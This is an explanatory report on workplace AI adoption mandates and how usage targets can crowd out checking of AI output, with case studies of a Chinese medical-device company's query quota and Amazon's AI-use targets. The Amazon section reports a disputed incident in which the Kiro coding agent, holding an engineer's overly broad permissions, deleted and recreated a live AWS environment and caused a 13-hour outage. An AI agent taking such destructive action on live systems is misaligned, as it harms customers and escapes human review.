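# Adoption mandates and the pressure to deploy AI before it is verified

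## What adoption mandates are and which checks they can weaken

An adoption mandate is an instruction from an organization's leaders that staff must use artificial intelligence (AI), or that a team must put an AI system into service, usually with a target, a deadline or a penalty. These mandates spread through technology companies in 2025, often as public memos. On April 7, Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff that they must all learn to apply AI to their jobs, and that teams must show why AI could not do the work before asking for new hires. Duolingo, the language-learning app, announced a similar policy the same month, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *No AI, no job*.

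The mandated tools are mostly chatbots and coding assistants, and the wrong text or code they produce can look much like the right kind. Someone therefore has to check all of their output, and often the same people have to do this in the same hours as the work required by the mandate.

### Quotas, reviews and deadlines

The simplest adoption mandate is a usage target, which sets a required amount of AI use. On March 31, 2025, the chief executive's office of a large medical-device company in China ordered about 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant, and set a fine for those who repeatedly fell short. Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026), who had access to the company's query logs, give the terms of the order in *When Less Is More*.

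Other employers count AI use in performance reviews or promotion. Meta told its employees in 2025 to start documenting their "AI-driven impact". In 2026 this became a formal part of evaluation, affecting bonuses and promotions, and dashboards now track each team's adoption (eWeek, *Meta Makes AI Adoption a Formal Part of Performance Reviews*, 2026). In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of its AI tools, and it began collecting some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The rule exempts staff in 12 European countries, on US federal contracts and in certain joint ventures (The Irish Times, *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools*, 2026). Ring, Amazon's home-security business, requires all applicants for promotion to explain how they use AI, according to Burleigh's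 *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (2026). Such rules often don't specify how much use is enough, so an ambitious employee has no obvious point at which to stop.

A deadline can apply to a result or to a launch. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a deadline for a result, emailing its engineers the goal of doubling their productivity through AI within twelve months. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it joins the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed the company for 28 months and found that it came close to the goal in April 2026. A launch deadline, which fixes the day a system goes into service, affects testing more directly because final tests come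 late in a project and any earlier delay reduces the time left for them.

### From usage targets to spending caps

By mid-2026 several companies that had encouraged heavy use of AI tools were limiting it because of the cost. Employers pay for many of these tools by the token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes, and coding agents call a model many times during one task. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget in four months. Willison (2026), in *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs*, was not surprised, since Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could foresee how popular coding agents would become. Uber now limits each employee to $1,500 a month for each coding tool, as a company spokesperson confirmed in Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026).

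Two weeks later, *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) listed AT&T, Meta and Walmart among the companies that, like Uber, had new limits, and reported that Amazon had scrapped a leaderboard that ranked staff by AI use. In August, Microsoft moved to curb spending after finding employees who spent between $10,000 and $28,000 a month, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft cracks down on employee AI use after one worker spent $28,000*. Apple lowered an existing cap in November, according to *Apple lowers employees' AI spending cap* (Tilo, 2026).

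Accenture went through both phases within eight months. In October a leaked memo described central funding of $29 per person per month for Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and said that spending above that needed authorization and would be charged to a project budget. Accenture disputes that this is a firm limit and says the figure illustrated one part of its funding approach. Waterschoot (2026), in *AI is getting the travel-policy treatment*, finds the design reasonable but is more struck that the order to use the tools came first, followed by the bill and then the cap.

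This shift is only partial, however. In *从"Token竞赛"到"Token节流*, the Chinese financial reporter 张 quotes the chief executive of the cloud-storage company Box, who said it had never run a leaderboard and so had nothing to undo, and an engineering head at the data company Databricks, who said its engineers still had no spending limit. Some workplaces still require a set number of tokens or a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) excerpted in November. In December, companies were still adding AI to year-end reviews, as Stoller (2026) reported in *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*. Employees can now be rewarded in reviews for using AI while a budget limits how much they use it.

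The caps remove the incentive to use tokens without limit, but they don't reward people for checking AI output. They could even discourage some checking, since automated code review also uses tokens.

### Validation, escalation and rollback

Validation means testing whether a system is accurate and reliable enough for its intended use before people depend on it. For example, a dental practice that buys a system to send patients automatic appointment reminders could run it for two weeks alongside the receptionist's usual phone calls and compare the dates.

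Suppose the system goes live and three patients arrive on the wrong day. The receptionist sees the pattern first but has no authority to suspend the system. Escalation is how someone who sees a problem reaches a person with the power to act on it, in this case the dentist who owns the practice. Rollback means withdrawing a deployed system or change and returning to the earlier state. Here, the owner would switch the system off and the receptionist would go back to calling patients. This works only if the practice has kept its call list and the receptionist still has hours free for calling.

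Suppose the owner now announces a mandate that all reminders be automatic by June 1, and the office manager's bonus depends on it. The two-week comparison is the easiest practice to drop, because nothing visibly breaks on the day the manager drops it. The receptionist's report becomes unwelcome news for the manager, who is expected to pass it on. Switching the system off would mean missing a target that had been met. All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The three practices can also weaken separately. A well-tested system may still be hard to withdraw, and an untested one may do little harm if the owner hears of trouble on the first morning.

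All three are internal controls, which are the rules, permissions, reviews and tests that an organization uses to prevent, catch or limit errors. Two other internal controls matter for AI. A scope limit restricts the system's tasks, data or permissions. For example, the practice might allow it to send reminders for check-ups but not for surgery. A second review is a check of AI-assisted work by someone other than the person who produced it.

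### Why a target can displace checking

Economists described this problem in general terms long before generative AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked how an employer should pay a worker with several tasks when only some of them can be measured. Their opening example is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drill what the test covers and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

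The pay formula is

S = αx + β

where S is pay, x is the measured result, α is the bonus for each unit of x, and β is the fixed part of the wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom apply it to a building contractor whose punctuality the homeowner can measure and whose courtesy and attention to detail the homeowner cannot. They assume that the contractor's effort costs depend only on total time, however divided, and that the contractor will put in some hours willingly even without a bonus. They also assume that the job is worth nothing if the unmeasured part gets no attention at all. It follows that the best bonus is zero. With α at zero the contractor is indifferent between the tasks and will divide the time as the homeowner asks. With any α above zero, an hour of measured work pays and an hour of unmeasured work does not, so every hour goes to the former.

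The same reasoning applies to an analyst with ten hours to divide between producing reports with AI and checking them. The figures are invented for illustration. In an hour, the analyst can produce six drafts or check four. One draft in ten contains a serious error, which checking finds and fixes. A correct report is worth $50 to the employer, and a report with an uncaught error costs the employer $300. An unchecked draft is worth, on average, 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $300 = $15. The employer pays the analyst $300 plus $2 per draft, and nothing extra for checking.

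| Hours producing | Hours verifying | Drafts | Drafts checked | Analyst's pay | Value to employer before pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 24 | $348 | $1,200 |
| 7 | 3 | 42 | 12 | $384 | $1,050 |
| 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 | $420 | $900 |

Each hour that the analyst shifts from verifying to producing adds $12 to the analyst's pay and reduces the value of the work by $50. An analyst who maximizes pay spends all ten hours producing, and the employer keeps $480 after wages. If the employer instead pays a flat $348 (α = 0, β = 348), the analyst earns the same however the hours are divided and has no reason to refuse to spend four hours producing and six verifying. The employer then keeps $852, even though the dashboard shows 24 drafts instead of 60.

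The example drops Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that unchecked work is worthless, so whether the bonus does harm depends on how much an escaped error costs. At $250 per escaped error, 60 unchecked drafts and 24 checked ones are worth the same. Below that figure, the employer does better with the unchecked drafts, and the bonus does no harm. A usage target may therefore be harmless for brainstorming product names but could be harmful for writing dosage instructions. An employer who has skipped validation does not know the error rate, and so cannot tell whether a target will do harm on a given task.

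Where effort shifts less completely from one task to the other, the remedy is a smaller bonus instead of none. For a worker who is indifferent to risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula reduces to

α = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value of a little more measured work, and B₂ is the value of a little more unmeasured work. The fraction, which comes from the worker's effort costs, is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. If an extra unit of output is worth 10, and producing it displaces half a unit of checking worth 12 per unit, the right bonus is 10 − 6 = 4, rather than the 10 an employer would set by looking only at output.

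Real mandates do not fit this scheme exactly. A quota rewards nothing beyond its threshold. At the medical-device company, employees earned nothing extra for queries after the 200th each month. This limits how much time the quota can affect, but it also invites gaming, which is activity meant to meet a target rather than do the work (called "tokenmaxxing" when the target is AI usage). Gong and colleagues classed 31 percent of queries under the quota as repeated or off-task. Leaderboards and contests for promotion have no such threshold. Workers also have reasons for checking that are outside any bonus formula, such as professional pride and fear of blame.

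*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, hand it to an AI system, or hand it over and check the result. The worker weighs what they personally gain from success and lose from failure against the effort involved. Checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an AI error, multiplied by what the worker gains from catching and correcting it, exceeds the effort of checking. Workers who are poor at spotting errors may therefore rationally choose not to check, and small differences in that skill can lead to sharply different behavior.

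Huang and colleagues do not model a usage target, but a small bonus for each delegated task can represent one. In their illustrative setting, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time and the AI 65 percent, and success is worth 14 units more to the worker than failure. Delegating without checking therefore lowers the worker's expected payoff by 1.4 units. If doing the task by hand takes only 1 unit of effort, a worker who is bad at finding errors does it by hand. With a bonus of 0.5, delegating gains that worker 1.5 units in saved effort and bonus, which exceeds the 1.4 lost. The worker now delegates without checking, and the success rate drops by ten percentage points. The harm comes from people who had good reason to avoid the tool and now use it; the bonus does not make careful checkers any less careful.

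The software company with the doubling goal offers a partial test of these ideas. He et al. found that the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled, that automated review covered more changes than human review within months, and that the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The two-task model would predict this where merged changes count and careful reading does not. Yet the rates of reverts (rollbacks of individual code changes) and later fixes stayed flat. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught what the humans no longer did, or the lost comments had prevented few faults. Some faults may also not have surfaced yet.

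Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest changing the job as well as the pay. An employer can give easily measured tasks to one person and hard-to-measure ones to another, and reward output strongly only in the first job. This is an economic argument for a second review by someone whose standing does not depend on volume. Employers can also choose a measure that competes less with checking. The cybersecurity company Mimecast grades its employees on AI but gives no credit for time saved, Stoller reports. If it did, every minute they spent on verification would count against them.

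### The case for mandates

Without a mandate, many employees may never try a tool that would help them. At the medical-device company, only 14.8 percent of employees had submitted any queries in the month before the quota. Another 31.2 percent did so for the first time in April 2025, the first month under the rule, and 9.1 percent more followed in May. Gong and colleagues treat this rise as descriptive because the quota applied to the whole company at once, leaving no comparison group, but such a large jump right after a month of low use is hard to attribute to chance. Seniority can add to the reluctance. Three executives at the Big Four accounting and consulting firms told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that senior managers and partners had been harder to persuade than junior staff.

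The better argument for mandates is that staff need practice with a tool to learn where it fails. Someone who has used it only twice cannot verify its output well or judge whether it deserves wider use. He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI and kept rising with accumulated use, to about one and a half times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but the pattern fits the view that the benefit comes with practice. If practice also makes people better at spotting errors, a mandate could strengthen checking in the long run, provided staff have time to learn. Duolingo's engineering chief advised the team to spend 10 percent of its time experimenting with the tools. A quota alone does not provide that time, and He and colleagues cite earlier interview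 research on a "productivity pressure paradox", in which raising expectations without giving people time to build skill undermines the gains managers want.

The learning argument for mandates tends to leave out that voluntary use is a rough form of validation. When people who could use a tool keep choosing not to, either they have not learned it or it is not much good. Once use is compulsory, usage counts can no longer help distinguish between the two. Two people familiar with Accenture's policy called some of its tools "broken slop generators". They may be wrong, and one of them was not subject to the rule, but a working escalation route should carry such a complaint to someone who can test it. Log-in counts will not show whether anyone did. In the Washington Post report that Slashdot excerpted, Arvind Karunakaran, a management researcher at Stanford, says that mandates may raise productivity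 at first, but that employees later tend to disengage and find ways to tick the box.

### Three grades of evidence

When an AI system fails in public, observers often blame pressure from leadership. The evidence for that claim falls into three grades of strength.

- **Documented target.** An email, memo, official record or study shows an instruction with a number, a date or a stated consequence. The 200-query quota and the doubling goal both qualify, and so does Accenture's promotion rule, which publishes no number but makes promotion conditional on use.
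- **Documented pressure without a target.** Leaders made plain that they wanted AI used or launched, but no figure, deadline or penalty is on record. Google in mid-2025 is a mild example: it had no mandate, a senior director said, but expected people to work in the most efficient way, including with AI.
- **Neither.** The failure is on record, and nothing public shows that anyone pressed for speed or use. Pressure may still have existed, but its existence is then a guess.

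The grades describe how well the record shows that there was pressure, not how much the pressure contributed to the failure. Even when a failure followed a documented target, the pressure's contribution is still uncertain.

A mandate can lead to more errors without weakening any check, because people use AI more. Suppose staff use AI for 1,000 tasks a month and 2 percent of the results contain an error that the checks miss. If a mandate triples use to 3,000 tasks and everyone checks exactly as before, missed errors rise from 20 to 60. The remedy would be different from the one for a company that had stopped testing.

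Timing also makes a mandate's effects hard to isolate, because a mandate usually arrives together with new tools, new models, reorganizations or job cuts. He and colleagues decline to estimate a direct effect of the doubling goal because it began on the same date for everyone, so they could not separate its effect from other changes across the company at that time, including the arrival of a new coding tool. Output barely moved at the announcement and rose as individual developers took up AI. There is also a selection problem, because a company that has advertised its AI ambitions is likely to attract more attention when something goes wrong than a quiet one with the same fault.

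Better evidence would come from a comparison or a record of the decision. The medical-device company's branches lowered the quota at different times, which let Gong and colleagues compare employees under the two targets in the same month. Most public failures don't allow such a comparison. For those, the most persuasive evidence would be a record showing that someone cancelled a test to meet a date, a manager declined to pass on a warning, or executives postponed a withdrawal because the system counted toward a goal.

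## A medical-device company's quota of 200 AI queries a month

The company that set the 200-query quota makes devices for heart and vascular disease and employs about 9,000 people across China. Gong and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong call it MedTech Corp to protect its identity. On March 1, 2025, the company opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 employees outside production, in sales, research, technical support and administration. It had built the assistant on language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained it further on company technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A salesperson could use the assistant to prepare a hospital profile and sales pitch for a visit in about 10 minutes instead of 40 to 60.

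By the end of March only 14.8 percent of employees had submitted a query, and on March 31 the chief executive's office made using AI compulsory. The notice required at least 200 "effective" queries a month, as Gong, Li and Pu (2026) report in *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption*, a teaching case on the same company. An employee who fell below 180 for the first time would receive a formal warning. Repeated shortfalls would bring a fine of RMB 200 (about $28), or roughly 2 percent of average monthly pay.

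The company enforced the quota using the monthly running total that the assistant showed each employee on screen. The total included questions an employee repeated word for word, so the word "effective" meant little in practice.

### How employees met the quota

The share of covered employees who had ever used the assistant reached 46 percent by the end of April and 59.1 percent by the end of June. Some of them would probably have tried it anyway, since the tool was only a month old when the quota began. After three months under threat of a fine, about 41 percent of covered employees had still never used it. Gong and colleagues do not report how many people the company warned or fined, so it is unclear how strictly the company enforced the quota.

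Among employees who used the assistant in a given month, 12 percent submitted exactly 200 queries and only 5 percent submitted more than 220. People who consulted it when their work called for it would have no reason to stop at the same round number. Employees also submitted more queries late in the month, with each of the last few workdays accounting for 7 to 8 percent of the month's total, compared with about 3 percent for each workday in the first half.

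These patterns suggest padding, but they do not reveal what people asked. For that, the researchers had the full text of every query. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched an earlier one from the same employee in the same month. They also had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, read each query together with the employee's position, department and branch, and assign it to one of three categories:

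- **Clearly work-related**, such as a request for a plan to test a new production line.
- **Generic or weakly work-related**, such as a question about aligning columns in a spreadsheet. Only about 3 percent of queries fell here.
- **Personal or off-task**, such as a request for a groom's wedding speech, or a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

The model's input did not include the date, the quota in force or the employee's sales, so none of these could influence its labels. The researchers then classed a query as low quality if it was repeated or off-task. Under the 200-query quota, 31 percent of queries were low quality.

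To check the model, three people labeled 1,000 randomly chosen queries with the same information and the same three categories. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that two labelers would reach by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of queries on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance alone. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa corrects for chance because most of the queries are work-related, so even careless labelers would often match. Kappa between the model and the majority of the three people was 0.815, which would mean agreement on about 93 percent of queries if chance alone would produce 60 percent. The people agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.872 on a version of the measure for several labelers.

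This confirms that the model applied the categories much as people would, but not that the categories capture why someone asked. The test for repeats missed employees who changed one word of an old question. The definitions also count a single term from the employee's field as clearly work-related, so a query containing only a product's name could pass. Other queries could be wrongly counted as padding, since some people repeat a question to get a better answer, and a personal question can be a reasonable way to learn a new tool. Gong and colleagues reply that repeats clustered near the monthly deadline and became rarer when the quota fell, although the assistant did not change. The 31 percent is therefore more likely to understate padding than overstate it.

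Few other studies can measure padding. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, November 2026) still described reports of employees inflating their AI use as anecdotal. The researchers had token counts for engineers at JetBrains, a maker of software-development tools, but no record of what the engineers asked. Among weeks in which engineers saved similar numbers of code changes, heavy users consumed at least 39 times as many tokens as light users. Some of that could be waste, but in a company survey most technical staff said they also used coding agents for research, analysis and planning, which may leave no trace in the code. High usage with little visible output is therefore weak evidence of padding unless someone reads the queries.

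### The complaints that lowered the quota

Branches told the chief executive's office that employees found it difficult and time-consuming to produce 200 queries a month. Headquarters concluded that the number was too high and lowered it to 100 in July, three months after the quota began. It did so without reviewing how employees used the assistant or what they asked it.

Within a few months, the employees burdened by the rule had reached someone who could change it, so in that sense escalation worked. But they complained about the time the queries took, which an employee could do without admitting to having asked the same one repeatedly. The company had the text of the queries, which would have revealed the padding. Most companies don't have such a record for coding agents. Agarwal and colleagues note that few record what employees type into them, so most see only the token count. If employees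 had found an easy way to pad, such as a script that submitted queries for them, they might not have complained, and headquarters might have had no reason to act.

Branches adopted the new target, which answered employees' complaints, much less evenly than the original one. The chief executive's office had announced the original target in a formal notice in March, but it announced the new one in a memo in July. Some branches treated the memo as binding, while others took it as a guideline and waited for written instructions. Of the 42 branches the researchers analyzed, which excluded four very small ones, 19 switched to 100 queries in July and eight more did so between August and December. The other 15, more than a third, still enforced 200 at the end of the year, almost six months after the memo. The assistant's screen showed employees their query count but not the target, so they could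 not learn of the change there.

### Which queries disappeared

The uneven rollout gave the researchers a comparison that the original mandate had not. In any month from July on, some employees faced a quota of 100 while others in the same company faced 200. The researchers used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In words, their equation is:

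an employee's queries in a month = that employee's usual level + the company-wide level for that month + the effect of the lower quota, if the branch has adopted it + everything else

The first term removes lasting differences between people, such as having a job that suits the assistant. The second removes anything that affects the whole company in a given month, such as a holiday. In an invented example, employees in one branch go from 95 queries to 60 after it adopts the lower quota, while employees in a branch that keeps the old one go from 90 to 84. Queries fall by 35 in the first branch and 6 in the second, so the estimated effect of the lower quota is a drop of 29. The actual estimate, based on about 44,000 monthly records, is also close to 29.

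| Monthly outcome per employee | Estimated effect of the lower quota | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | −42.9 to −16.9 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | −33.1 to −19.0 |
| Non-repeated, work-related queries | −2.7 | −14.2 to +7.5 |
| Sales (sales staff only) | +7% | +1% to +15% |

The first row shows a fall of about 30 percent from the average. It is much smaller than 100 because the average includes many employees who submitted nothing or had never come near 200. About 90 percent of the queries that disappeared (26.0 of 28.7) were repeated or off-task. On this estimate, the company lost very little of its work-related AI use.

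The last part of that claim is the least certain. The interval for work-related queries extends to a loss of 14 a month, or half of the total decline. When the researchers allowed each branch its own underlying trend, the estimated loss of work-related queries grew to 8.7 a month, and repeated or off-task queries made up 73 percent of the decline instead of 90.

The average also combines two groups that responded differently. Employees who had submitted between 180 and 220 queries in at least one month under the old quota cut their total by about 59 a month, and roughly 20 of those were non-repeated and work-related. Everyone else kept the same total, but with about 13 fewer repeated or off-task queries and 14 more work-related ones. Either the lower quota led the first group to drop some useful queries, or many of their work-related queries had also been filler. The second explanation seems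 more likely for people who had been trying to meet a quota, but the text of the queries isn't enough to tell which is right.

Even people who had tried the assistant before it was required reduced their use by about 53 queries a month, and most of the queries they dropped were repeated or off-task. So the quota led willing users, as well as people with no interest in the tool, to pad their query counts.

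Lowering the quota to 100 did not end the behavior. Of active employees, 11 percent stopped at exactly 100, and 18 percent of queries were still repeated or off-task. But a quarter of active employees submitted more than 110, whereas only one in twenty had gone past 220 under the quota of 200. First-time use did not fall, and may have risen slightly around the switch. This weakens the argument that a quota has to be demanding to get people started, though the company never started at 100, and no branch dropped the quota altogether.

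### Why the sales result is weaker than the usage result

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the lower quota, employees in the branches that switched would have changed in the same way as those in the branches that had not. But the switching dates were not random, because local human-resources teams decided how to read a memo. A team that acts quickly on a memo may also run its branch better in other ways, and the branches where employees had complained most may have switched first.

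Gong and colleagues looked for signs of such differences. Before the change, employees in branches that later switched averaged 88 queries a month, compared with 67 in branches that never did, and 51 percent of them were active, compared with 39 percent. With only 27 branches in one group and 15 in the other, these gaps could be chance. The method also subtracts any constant gap, so only a gap that was widening or narrowing would bias the estimate, and the researchers found no such change in the months before each switch. They also shuffled the switching dates among branches 1,000 times. Few of the shuffled versions produced effects as large as the real ones, so luck is an unlikely explanation, but this test does not address whether better-run branches switched earlier.

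The check for earlier drift also has known weaknesses. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a review of the method, warns that trends can match perfectly before a change and still diverge after it, and that the usual tests often miss real differences. It describes simulations, based on articles in three leading economics journals, in which drift that the tests would catch only half the time often distorted the result by as much as the estimated effect. At MedTech, the 19 branches that switched in July have only four earlier months to examine, and the first of those came before the quota existed.

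In each branch, employees' monthly counts clustered near 200 until the branch switched and near 100 afterward, which shows that they responded to the number their own branch enforced. This pattern is better evidence for the usage results than any test of trends, because a difference in management quality that developed slowly would not produce it.

The sales result has no such support. Only sales staff had individual output records, and the researchers had these for more than 500 people in eight branches, although the company has more than 2,000 sales staff, according to the teaching case. The estimate held when they left out any one branch, so no single branch explains it. But 7 percent is a large gain from submitting about 30 fewer queries a month, as sales staff did after the cut. A month of 21 eight-hour days has 168 hours, and 7 percent of that is nearly 12 hours. If sales rose in proportion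 to the time available for selling, each dropped query would have had to take about 23 minutes, but repeating an old question takes seconds.

The study's correlations support the same conclusion. From month to month, each extra repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025 percent lower sales. Sales staff made about 28 fewer of these queries a month, which would predict a gain of 0.7 percent, a tenth of the estimate. The correlations may understate the harm, for instance if padding their query counts at the end of the month took staff away from customers just as they were closing deals. Gong and colleagues say they cannot separate the possible mechanisms.

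Branches announced the lower quota through internal notices or meetings, and some may also have used the occasion to explain how to use the assistant well. That would help explain why the most job-specific queries rose by 11.5 a month, from an earlier average of 12 to 15. A lower quota gives people a reason to stop padding, but it is less obvious why they would ask so many more good questions. The interval for the sales effect starts at 1 percent, and the true effect of the quota itself may well be near that end.

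The January teaching case claimed more than this evidence supports. Gong, Li and Pu wrote that a high total number of queries was associated with lower sales, and that padding caused "tangible lost sales". In the fuller study, published in September, the link between total queries and sales is too weak to distinguish from zero. Repeated or off-task queries are associated with lower sales, and work-related ones with higher sales, but this may be because salespeople ask better questions in months when they have real deals to work on.

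### The accuracy of the assistant's answers

The researchers recorded employees' questions but did not measure whether the assistant's answers were right, and they do not know whether employees used them. The study therefore shows that a quota distorted the company's usage data, but not that employees stopped verifying AI output. The two-task model of incentives would, however, predict less checking where only queries are counted.

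Some companies keep records that could reveal such a change. At the software company that aimed to double its merged code changes, He and colleagues found that the share of changes with at least one human review fell from 89 to 68 percent. MedTech's logs have no equivalent measure. To look for such a change at MedTech, researchers would need to compare branches under the two quotas by how often employees corrected an answer before using it, or by how many errors reached customers and regulators.

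Much of the padding probably did little direct harm, because nobody relies on the answer to a question they asked only to raise a count. The risk comes from the work-related queries. One of the researchers' examples is a question about whether the "mechanical safety" of a powered medical device falls under the requirements for electrical safety. They classify this query as high-quality, and would do so even if the assistant answered wrongly and the employee copied the answer into a regulatory file. A lower quota that removes the padding and keeps questions like this one makes the usage data more accurate, but it doesn't make the answers any safer.

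The distorted data could still mislead whoever decides what the assistant does next. An executive who saw 1,000 queries on a dashboard would not know that about 310 of them were repeated or off-task, and might conclude from the total that the assistant was ready for more important work. There is no sign that MedTech made this mistake, but headquarters set the quota and then halved it without anyone checking what the counted queries were.

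How far the result applies to other employers depends partly on the kind of target they set. MedTech's quota was individual and carried a fine. Korn Ferry's *The ‘Carrot’ Approach to AI* (2025) describes a law firm that instead promised its employees a $1,000 bonus for one million collective uses of Microsoft's Copilot. A shared target with a reward gives each person less reason to pad their usage, since one employee's extra prompts barely affect the total. Employees also have no individual quota to stop at, so padding would be harder to detect from the counts.

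## Amazon's weekly-use target and its disputed outages

The padded queries at the medical-device company wasted time, but a chatbot's answer has no effect until a person acts on it. By contrast, some of the AI tools that Amazon's engineers use can change live software directly. Amazon has a target for how many of its developers use AI. Between December 2025 and March 2026, several of its systems failed, at least two of them after an engineer had relied on an AI tool. The Financial Times reported that AI was an important cause. Amazon disputes this and several of the newspaper's other claims.

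### The target and the push toward Kiro

Amazon wants more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week, as Tilo reported in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026). Leaders have tracked adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, which summarizes the Financial Times report. Engadget mentions the goal alongside Kiro, the coding tool Amazon launched in July 2025, but Tilo's wording suggests that any AI tool counts. Kiro is an agent, meaning it can edit files and run commands for the user as well as suggest code.

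A developer who asks an AI tool one question a week counts toward this target as much as one who works with an agent all day. The target therefore gives developers little reason to inflate their usage, and no particular reason to let an agent act freely on a live system.

Amazon's retail division has more demanding goals. It tracks AI adoption in more than 2,100 engineering teams, according to Shopifreaks' *Amazon is tracking AI adoption among 2,100+ retail engineering teams* (2026), which summarizes an internal document that Business Insider obtained. Among other things, the division measures weekly deployments (releases of new code into service) per engineer and "Value Deriving Events", which count how often engineers generate output or give feedback with AI tools. It wants 80 percent of its teams to adopt "AI-native" practices, and about 60 percent had done so by February 2026. It also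 expects at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold this year. A team that produces ten times as much has a tenth of the time to review each change, unless reviewing also gets faster or the team adds reviewers.

In an internal document described by People Matters, Amazon cites Goodhart's law, the idea that a metric can distort behavior once it becomes a target, but also tells teams to "set clear adoption and engagement targets". Two people with knowledge of Clarity, an internal Amazon system, told Perloff in *How Amazon Tracks Employee AI Usage* that it tracks how often employees use AI tools.

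Amazon nevertheless says it does not require teams to use AI or treat employees' usage as a performance metric, and that it monitors token use to understand costs and efficiency, according to Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard*. This can be consistent with the 80 percent target, since a goal for developers as a group doesn't oblige any one of them to use AI. But a manager whose team is at 60 percent still has a reason to pressure the people who don't. The target and the tracking are the reasons to call this an adoption mandate. No fine or formal warning for falling short has been reported at Amazon, unlike at the medical-device company.

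Amazon also steered engineers toward Kiro, its own AI coding tool. In a November 2025 memo, it told them it would keep supporting the outside AI coding tools already in use but did not plan to add more, according to Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). Amazon sells Kiro by subscription, so heavy internal use helps it improve the product and persuade customers to buy it. Some developers objected to limits on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which Amazon's cloud business was offering to customers. Amazon later opened up both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to employees. By then, it said, 83 percent of its engineers were using Kiro, according to Futurism's *Kiro Dreams of AI Sushi*. That kind of figure was weak evidence that engineers preferred Kiro while the limits were in force, because they had fewer alternatives.

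### The December 2025 interruption of Cost Explorer

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents computing power and storage to other organizations. Its Cost Explorer tool shows customers what they are spending. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers let Kiro make changes to a live AWS system, and that Kiro determined the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". GeekWire reports both their account and Amazon's.

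An environment is the set of servers, settings and data that a program needs to run. Engineers often delete and rebuild a test environment because nobody else depends on it. When an agent deletes a live environment, customers lose the service until a person or the agent rebuilds it. In this case, the interruption lasted 13 hours.

Kiro could do this because it had the engineer's permissions. Companies commonly control access to their systems through roles, named sets of permissions that a person or program takes on for a task. Amazon told The Stack that the engineer "was using a role with broader permissions than expected". AWS employees said the company treats an AI tool as an extension of the person using it and gives it the same permissions, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims*.

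Tom's Hardware adds that no second person had to approve the change. Normally two people must approve what Kiro proposes, according to Gizmodo. Amazon says that Kiro by default asks for authorization before it takes any action, and that users choose which actions it may take. That request goes to the engineer already running the tool, so it is not a second review.

Amazon blamed an overly broad role, which explains why the command worked but not why the default request for authorization failed to stop it. The engineer may have approved the deletion without understanding what it would do, or may have set Kiro to proceed without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the AI resolve an issue "without intervention", which fits the second possibility better.

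### What Amazon accepts about December

Amazon published a rebuttal on February 20, 2026, a day after the Financial Times report. Amazon accepts that a misconfigured role caused an interruption in December. It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 geographic regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. GeekWire reports that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also accepts that an AI tool was involved, but told the Financial Times that the tool's involvement was a "coincidence".

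TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. Amazon also called the interruption "brief" without saying how long it lasted. Thirteen hours is hard to call brief, but the practical harm seems to have been small. The senior AWS employee who criticized the company agreed, calling the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

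Amazon and the Financial Times both accept that there were two events, but they disagree most loudly about whether the second was in AWS. The newspaper reported at least two AWS outages involving AI tools. Amazon had told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error, not AI error", and that the second had not affected a "customer-facing AWS service". In its rebuttal, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the second event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon.

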